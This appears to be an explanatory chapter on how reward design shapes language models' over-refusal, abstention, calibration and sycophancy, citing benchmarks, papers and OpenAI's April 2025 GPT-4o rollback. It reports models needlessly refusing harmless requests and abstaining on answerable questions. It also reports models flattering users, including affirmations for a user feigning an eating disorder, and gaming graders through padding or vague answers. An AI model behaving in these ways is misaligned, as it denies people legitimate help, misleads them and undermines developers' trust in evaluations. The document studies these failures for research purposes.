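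A harm test alone can hide needless refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) notes that a harm classifier labels the refusal of a harmless request "safe", because the refusal contains nothing harmful. A model can therefore get a perfect harm score by refusing everything, just as it can get a perfect over-refusal score by answering everything. Developers have to report both scores for the same model version and system prompt.

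*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test that was built automatically. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. The test also includes 600 harmful prompts as a check.

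OR-Bench reports a rank correlation of 0.89, across 32 models, between how often a model refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 cut refusals on the benchmark's hard subset of harmless prompts from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts. The correlation describes the models tested and doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 version, while refusing far more of the harmful ones.

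Figures from the hard subset need care because it contains only prompts that leading models refused, and some of these may be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their filter are harmful, which would be about 1,400 of the 80,000. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the harmful share of the hard subset could be considerably higher, and some refusals counted as errors could be correct.

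Refusal rates also vary between tests. In the OpenAI experiment, the model trained on human safety comparisons refused 15.6% of harmless prompts in the company's own test but only 4.5% of the XSTest prompts.

### Safe-completions

Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse, so its response depends heavily on how the request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave full technical details in response to a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework compound, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

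OpenAI therefore changed the training for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for an answer that complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for a minor one. An answer can earn a helpfulness score either by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

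Suppose a bare refusal has a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.1. Its reward is the product, 0.1, so refusing is no longer an easy way to score well. For a dangerous request, a full answer has a safety of 0 and gets no reward, while safe general advice with a helpfulness of 0.6 scores 0.6. For the Python question, a full answer scores 1. If the safety grader mistakenly gives that answer 0.5 because of the word "kill", its reward is still higher than the refusal's, but a mistaken safety score of 0 would make it lower.

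However, multiplying the scores can favour small violations that make an answer more useful. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation might have a safety score of 0.7 and receive a reward of 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 for safe general advice.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair were similar to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and differed only in the kind of safety training they received. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. A grading model rated four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It rated helpfulness only for safe answers, on a scale from 1 to 4.

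In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the intent was clearly harmless or malicious. Helpfulness rose slightly on the harmless and unclear prompts, and by more than one point on the malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on the unclear prompts and by 10 on the malicious ones, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new reward.

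Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale, which scores a bare refusal lowest and a refusal with safety advice higher. The training reward also favours refusals with advice over bare ones. The small gain on harmless prompts is better evidence about over-refusal, but the published comparison gives average helpfulness, not the share of harmless requests each model refused. In the controlled pair, safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, as would be expected from a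 reward that tolerates small violations.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work on safe answers that explain and suggest alternatives, though its own method keeps the refusal and improves what the model adds to it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3, refusals by OpenAI's models became less apologetic and more judgemental about the request, and redirected users more often. The new reward would encourage redirection, but the paper does not establish whether the decline in apologies was deliberate or a side effect of training for something else.

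### Over-refusal in 2026

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models rarely refused prompts from the classic over-refusal tests, so those tests can now hardly distinguish between them. But even excluding the clearly harmful prompts, each model had between 9 and 144 prompts that it refused on some tries and answered on others. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on what the user asks for. When Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable instructions as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the refusal disappeared in 263 cases.

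Some of the remaining blocks come from a classifier, a program separate from the model that developers now often use to check requests for dangerous subjects. Jordan counted these blocks separately from the models' own refusals because nothing a user says earlier in the conversation can change them. Changing the reward that trains the model would not remove them either.

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's tests, show that over-refusal also varies by subject. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Cybersecurity is harder, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, according to Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5.

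### When needless refusals are worth accepting

Such a trade can be reasonable if the possible harm is severe. Suppose a fraction p of the people who send a certain request are dangerous, answering one of them does harm H, and answering anyone else does good B. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B. If H is 10,000 times B and one person in 1,000 is dangerous, the expected harm of answering is about ten times the expected benefit, so refusing is better even though 999 of every 1,000 refusals are needless.

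Anthropic uses a similar argument for Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model is more capable at cybersecurity, the company kept a wide safety margin in its classifiers, knowing they would block some harmless uses. It had also reduced false alarms since the launch of Fable 5. Developers can adjust a classifier like this without retraining the model.

The calculation assumes that the only choices are a full answer and a refusal, but partial answers and answers from a weaker model preserve some of the benefit to harmless users. In OpenAI's test of partial answers on 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the controlled safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful. *Behold Mythos!* reports that developers can set Fable 5 to hand flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them.

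H should also include only harm that a refusal would prevent. If an attacker can find the same information elsewhere, or get it by rewording the question as in the o3 example, a refusal prevents less harm but is just as bad for harmless users. For "How can I kill a Python process?", H is close to zero whoever asks, so no plausible weighting of the two errors would justify a refusal.

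## Penalties for wrong answers and excessive abstention

A model abstains when it answers "I don't know", which is different from refusing a request because it could cause harm. Language models often make up facts they don't know, an error researchers call hallucination. Developers can discourage this by subtracting points for wrong answers. The penalty encourages abstention, but the model may then also abstain on questions it could have answered.

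### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −p. If the model has a probability c of being right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × p = c × (1 + p) − p

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses p points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering has an expected score of c − p(1 − c), which is above zero only when c is greater than p ÷ (1 + p). A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. With no penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

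A model can follow this rule only if it is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a calibrated model is given 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on 40, 0.6 on 30 and 0.3 on the other 30.

| Penalty p | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Total score | Score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 63 | 37 | 0 | 63 | 63 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 16 | 30 | 38 | 26 |
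| 3 | 75% | 36 | 4 | 60 | 24 | −48 |

Raising the penalty p from 0 to 3 removes 33 wrong answers but also 27 right ones. Developers who choose p = 3 intend this trade-off, because they have decided that one wrong answer cancels out three right ones.

An unintended bias appears when the model misjudges its chances. Suppose p = 1 and the model treats the 0.6 questions as 0.4 questions. It then abstains on them, and its score falls from 38 to 32. If it instead treats the 0.3 questions as 0.6 questions, it answers everything and scores 26.

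Errors by the grader also cause bias. If a grader rejects one in ten right answers because of their wording, a model that is right 80% of the time gets credit only 72% of the time, and with p = 3 it should abstain. Such errors are common when graders require an exact match to a stored answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reviewed 150 responses and found 40 right answers that exact matching had marked wrong. They chose the sample to include different kinds of cases, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. A grader can also be so lenient that it accepts "sometime in autumn" when the question asks for a date, which lets the model avoid the penalty by being vague.

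### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models use p = 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a major reason models still hallucinate after training. It proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. In the example above, a model that abstains on the 30 hardest questions gets 54 points on such a test, while one that guesses on them gets 63. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

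One proposal is to add penalties to established tests and state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. For a threshold t, the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t), which is the earlier formula rearranged. A model that knows the threshold can adjust to it, so one model could be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a bold one under others.

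### Factuality rewards for long answers

A biography or an explanation contains many claims, so a single verdict of right or wrong doesn't suit it. A common alternative is factual precision, the share of claims that are correct. Leaving out a claim then works like abstaining. If the 100 questions in the example were possible claims in a long answer, including all of them would give a precision of 63%, including only the 40 safest would give 90%, and including a single certain claim would give 100%.

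In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that training on factuality alone could make answers much shorter and less detailed. They used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. In a first stage, they generated ten answers per prompt and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45% to 56%, but the average answer went from 23.5 correct claims to 17.5. The switch to a format with written reasoning may also have contributed to this fall.

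Rewarding detail creates another problem, because a model can add true statements that don't answer the question. When Chen and colleagues asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. They therefore tested a reward with three terms:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

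F is the number of correct claims and T is the total number of claims. The last term comes from an AI judge that compares the overall quality and relevance of the two answers. The researchers trained with GRPO and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a different judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Win rate |
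|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone did not reduce detail here. One possible reason is the +1 in the formula, which gives a single correct claim a score of only 0.5 and 50 correct claims a score of 0.98. The answers did become less relevant, and adding the detail term reduced relevance further, even though precision and detail both improved. This fits the pattern of bias substitution, since a correction for thin answers led to padding with irrelevant facts. The win rate rose above 50% only with the relevance term, and a large weight on detail brought it back below 50%.

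No people checked these results. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final precision figures, although they ran it with different models in each case. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly protects answer quality with a general preference score and a format reward. It also has a length penalty, which discourages padding but could cut useful detail.

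### Three-valued rewards

For short questions with known answers, developers can train directly on the scoring rule. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule with p = 1. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions.

When a GRPO group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a two-valued reward, with 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, scores them all equally, so the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward scores the abstentions above the wrong answers. If the group also contains right answers, those score highest, and abstentions may score below the group's average.

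Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns *a* points, the model should answer only when *c* is greater than (1 + *a*) ÷ 2. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, with documents retrieved by search.

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
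| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Both wrong and right answers become rarer as the threshold rises, as the rule predicts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the abstention reward controls this trade-off. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value, but they compare the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same rule as the 0 setting. If a wrong answer counted three times as much, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher.

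*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives 1 point for either a right answer or an abstention, and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining always scores at least as well as answering. The method works only because training changes the original model as little as possible. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and 28% of those in GPQA, a science test. Its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

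A later experiment casts doubt on how well the three-valued reward preserves correct answers. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the same two models, using a collection of search-engine queries called Natural Questions. Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9% and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 5.1%, while it abstained on the remaining 83% of questions. *KARL* describes this as excessive caution.

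Under the reward's own rule, however, the model improved from −21.5 to 6.8 points per 100 questions. With Gao and colleagues' alternative method, it got 26.3% of questions right and 24.2% wrong, for a score of only 2.1. Much of the lost accuracy therefore looks like the intended trade-off for a model that is usually wrong. For Llama, the alternative method scored higher even under this rule, with 26.0 points against 23.4.

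In their method, abstaining receives the same penalty as a wrong answer if any response in the group is right, and earns 1 point if none is. This discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can sometimes answer, but it also encourages guessing on questions it usually gets wrong. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the abstention reward more gradually, from 1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. The threshold for answering stays at 50%, but the gap between the expected rewards for answering and abstaining is wider on very easy and very hard questions.

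*TIAR* and *KARL* estimate the difficulty of each question from the model's own attempts. When some training questions have no answer, developers can label them as unanswerable instead of estimating their difficulty. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tested a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. Without it, the model did best on unanswerable questions but abstained far too often on answerable ones. A penalty of 1 corrected this better than a penalty of 0.5.

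### When training stops the model answering

A model that abstains on everything is clearly abstaining too much. In one run with the three-valued reward and small training batches, Gao and colleagues' model soon reached 100% abstention. Every response in a group then had the same score, so GRPO could not reinforce one response over another. Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to early training, when groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions outnumbered the other groups that influence abstention.

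Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically why a KL penalty may not prevent excessive abstention. Suppose the model first chooses between answering and abstaining, and answers with probability a. The reward's effect on this choice is proportional to a × (1 − a), and so is the KL penalty's pull back towards the original model. This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a = 0.001, so the pull that should restore the model's old behaviour weakens as the model stops answering.

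This need not affect questions the model can answer, since answering those earns points. But the same parameters control its behaviour on every question, so training against guesses on hard questions can also suppress answers to easy ones. In Che and colleagues' analysis, this happens only if answering everything would lose points on average. The 100-question example meets that condition at p = 3. Moving from answering everything to abstaining on everything would raise the score from −48 to 0, so the reward would improve steadily while the model became useless, even though the best policy would score 24.

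Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after about 6,300 steps.

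GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also change the effect of the penalty developers chose. Suppose one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions. After rescaling, the answer scores +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whether p is 1 or 9. Once answers are rare, training therefore behaves as if p were 1. With p = 3, it would encourage the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, even though the intended threshold is 75%.

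A high penalty does not always make a model stop answering, because the model may become more accurate as it trains. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 70.1% of its grade-school mathematics problems right before training. If the model could not tell which problems it would get right, abstaining would score better than answering at any penalty above 0.701 ÷ 0.299, or about 2.34. The model nevertheless kept answering at a penalty of about 2.9, but it stopped in both runs at a penalty of about 9.

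Bottman and Oblomkov explain the first result as a race between rising accuracy and a falling answer rate. They ran no control for this task, but they ran one for a related logic task, in which the safe option was an unchecked verdict. In nine runs below the threshold, they rewarded the riskier option at random, so getting better at it did not increase the reward. All nine runs collapsed, whereas five of the nine matching runs with an accurate checker did not.

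Another approach is to leave the answering model unchanged and decide afterwards which answers to show. Terven and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using thresholds of 65% and 85%. On TriviaQA, the original model answered 79% of the questions even when the prompt stated the threshold, and 43% of those answers were wrong. Four versions of reinforcement learning reduced both figures, but their average scores were close to zero, and the differences between versions varied from run to run.

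A separately trained copy of the model, which estimated whether each answer was right, did better. It let through answers to 31% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. But on Natural Questions its average score was still slightly below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The researchers had calibrated it only on TriviaQA.

### Rewarding honest confidence

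Developers can also have the model answer every question and state its confidence, then score both. Users or developers can later choose the confidence below which answers are withheld, without retraining the model. This works only if the model can't raise its expected reward by misstating its confidence, which is the defining property of a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. It charges (q − 1)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the true probability of being right is c, the expected charge is

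c × (1 − q)² + (1 − c) × q² = (q − c)² + c × (1 − c)

The last term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals c. If c is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and the outcome would encourage exaggeration, because the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.40 for stating 1.

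But the Brier score alone can reward wrong answers. An honest model with c = 0.3 pays 0.21 on average, whereas one that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0 pays nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined it with a point for correctness:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − Brier charge

For an honest model with confidence c, the expected reward is c − c × (1 − c) = c², so a more reliable answer always has a higher expected reward. Some proper scoring rules don't work in this formula. With the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, an honest answer with c = 0.3 has an expected reward of −0.31, which is lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

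Even c² gives little incentive to improve when c is near zero. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the expected reward is c + c², which rises appreciably even when c is near zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages. They removed some of those passages to create uncertainty. They compared their reward with ordinary training on correctness by measuring expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

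| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. It also helped on the other tests, but the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

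Che and colleagues' 2026 results support this approach. They trained their small model to answer every question and scored its confidence, using the same kind of mixture that had made it stop answering. The share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so the result does not show that the model would state its confidence equally well in words.

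A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting its confidence accurately, but does not ensure that its answer is useful. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to an exact date and a 99% probability to the event having happened in autumn. If the grader accepts both answers, the exact date has an expected reward of 0.09 and "in autumn" has 0.98. The reward strongly favours the less informative answer, although the stated confidence is accurate in both cases.

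Exact matching would reject "in autumn", but it works only for short answers and rejects some that are correct. For longer answers, developers need separate measures of detail and relevance, like those of Chen and colleagues, and the model can exploit errors in those too. An AI judge that sometimes gives credit for hedged wording can undermine the model's incentive to state its confidence honestly, so Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade.

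## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

When no program can check a chatbot's answers, developers can train it with a reward for answers that users like. In April 2025 OpenAI added such a reward to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy. It includes agreeing with a user's false belief, abandoning a right answer when the user objects, and praising work because the user likes it.

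### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It explained the incident briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

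Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

### How a new term changes the balance

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added newer data.

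OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had not set out to penalise any behaviour, but the case is relevant to penalties because adding any term to the reward, including a penalty, can change which answer scores highest.

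Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a seriously flawed business plan. The existing reward gives a candid answer 3 points and a flattering one 2. The developers then add 5 points times the chance that the user presses thumbs-up.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| New total | 3 + 5 × 0.6 = 6 | 2 + 5 × 0.9 = 6.5 |

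The existing reward still scores the candid answer 1 point higher, but the weighted new term scores the flattering one 1.5 points higher. Any weight above about 3.3 gives the flattering answer the higher total reward. With β = 1, adding the new term lowers the ideal policy's odds of giving the candid answer rather than the flattering one from 2.7 to 0.6 times the reference model's odds.

If training divides rewards by their standard deviation, adding a new signal can weaken the existing reward even if the new signal has nothing to do with flattery. If the new signal varies as much as the existing reward and is uncorrelated with it, the standard deviation of the total rises by a factor of √2, so the existing reward keeps about 71% of its former weight. OpenAI did not say whether its training rescales rewards this way.

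The company also said that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The changes could still be harmful together. If the candid answer scores 1 point higher than the flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points towards flattery, the candid answer still scores higher after any one or two changes, but lower after all three. Flattery would already become somewhat more common after the first change, but only a test that measured it would show the increase.

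Neither account gives the signals' weights, a measured rate of flattery or the result of training without the new signal. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including such data at all was risky because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

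### The checks before release

The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. These evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for problems such as hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

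OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The new model did well, but the measures included thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences, so the test largely rewarded the same thing as the new training signal. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery was likely to pass. Unlike an audit of the reward, the test used the trained model's own answers, so it could have exposed the flattery if OpenAI had measured flattery.

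Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the process.

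OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It released the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to consider blocking releases over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early test for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor. OpenAI also said it would give more weight in training to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over months might reveal advice that people later regret, but it would still measure approval.

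### When approval rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. For a given prompt, divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. At the exact optimum,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (m₁ ÷ m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r ÷ β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Agreement becomes more common when m₁ is larger than m₀. When the KL penalty is strong, this comes down to which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

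With a weaker KL penalty, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5, for an average of 0.25. With β = 5, m₁ ÷ m₀ is about 0.89, so training makes agreement less common. Lowering β to 1 raises the ratio to about 3.1, so training with the same reward makes agreement more common.

The tilt comes from the preference data. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score than correction exactly when the average log-odds of people preferring agreement are positive. The average is taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Agreement can therefore be the likelier choice in most pairs and still score lower on average. If people have a 60% chance of preferring it in nine pairs out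 of ten but only a 1% chance in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative and correction scores higher.

They also suggest that the tilt should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person often holds the false belief in question, whereas an independent rater may not. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up data do come from users rating answers to their own prompts.

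To see how common the tilt is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection chose sycophantic answers more often as N grew, while on the rest it chose them less often. An average over all questions would therefore hide part of the increase in flattery.

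### Penalising agreement

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for flattery, which requires a way to detect it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on about 400 examples to tell sycophantic answers from others using the reward model's internal activations. They then scaled the probe's sycophancy score to vary about three quarters as much as the original reward, and subtracted it from that reward.

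In the main test, a chatbot commented on 300 poems. The user said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing about it, and GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. A sycophantic chatbot comments more positively on a poem when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it. This gap widened when the researchers used the reward model UltraRM to select the best of up to 32 comments, but narrowed when they added the penalty. Selecting with a second reward model, Starling-RM, narrowed the gap even without the penalty, so learned rewards do not always favour flattery.

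Such a penalty can easily punish the wrong behaviour. The researchers found that training the probe only on questions of opinion, where every agreeing answer counted as sycophantic, taught it to penalise all agreement, so it would have penalised the chatbot even for agreeing that the earth is round. They added questions with known answers and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

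A similar problem may remain in the examples about poems. The sycophantic comment matched the user's opinion, whether positive or negative, and the alternative was always neutral, so a probe could learn to penalise any strong opinion. The main test would not detect this, because a chatbot that gave every poem the same bland comment would have no gap. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments became less useful.

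Shapira and colleagues instead derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The solution subtracts a fixed amount from every agreeing answer to the prompt:

λ = β × log(m₁ ÷ m₀), or 0 if that is negative

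In the example with β = 1, λ is about 1.12. The penalty divides the odds of agreeing by 3.1, which returns them to their original value. The penalty is zero where training would not have increased agreement, and it never applies when the user is right. A different penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a version with one λ for all prompts that contain a false belief.

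This is the smallest change in KL divergence, but that doesn't guarantee the best answers. The penalty treats all agreeing answers alike, so it leaves their relative odds unchanged. In the example, the answers that score 5 make up 5% of agreeing answers in the reference model but 89% after training, with or without the penalty. If those are the most gushing answers, the model will agree no more often than before, but will gush nearly every time it agrees.

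The correction also needs a detector that recognises both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. For example, it could learn to endorse a mistaken view through selective framing, without explicitly agreeing. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their correction, and they leave open how much of the benefit of ordinary training it would preserve.

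### Models that reject valid corrections

A model that never changes its answer avoids sycophancy, but it also keeps its wrong answers when the user is right. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured this side effect in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, using 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer but admitted to being unsure.

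| How often the model accepted the correction | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| The researchers' own method | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned models had learned to disagree with users' false claims, but they also rejected most of the true ones. The researchers' own method, which rewards each reasoning step for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, largely avoided this problem.

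The acceptance rate alone is an ambiguous measure, though. A model that always gives in would score 100%, and the user in this test offered no evidence. The step-by-step prompt, for example, had one of the highest acceptance rates but hardly reduced sycophancy and sometimes made it worse.

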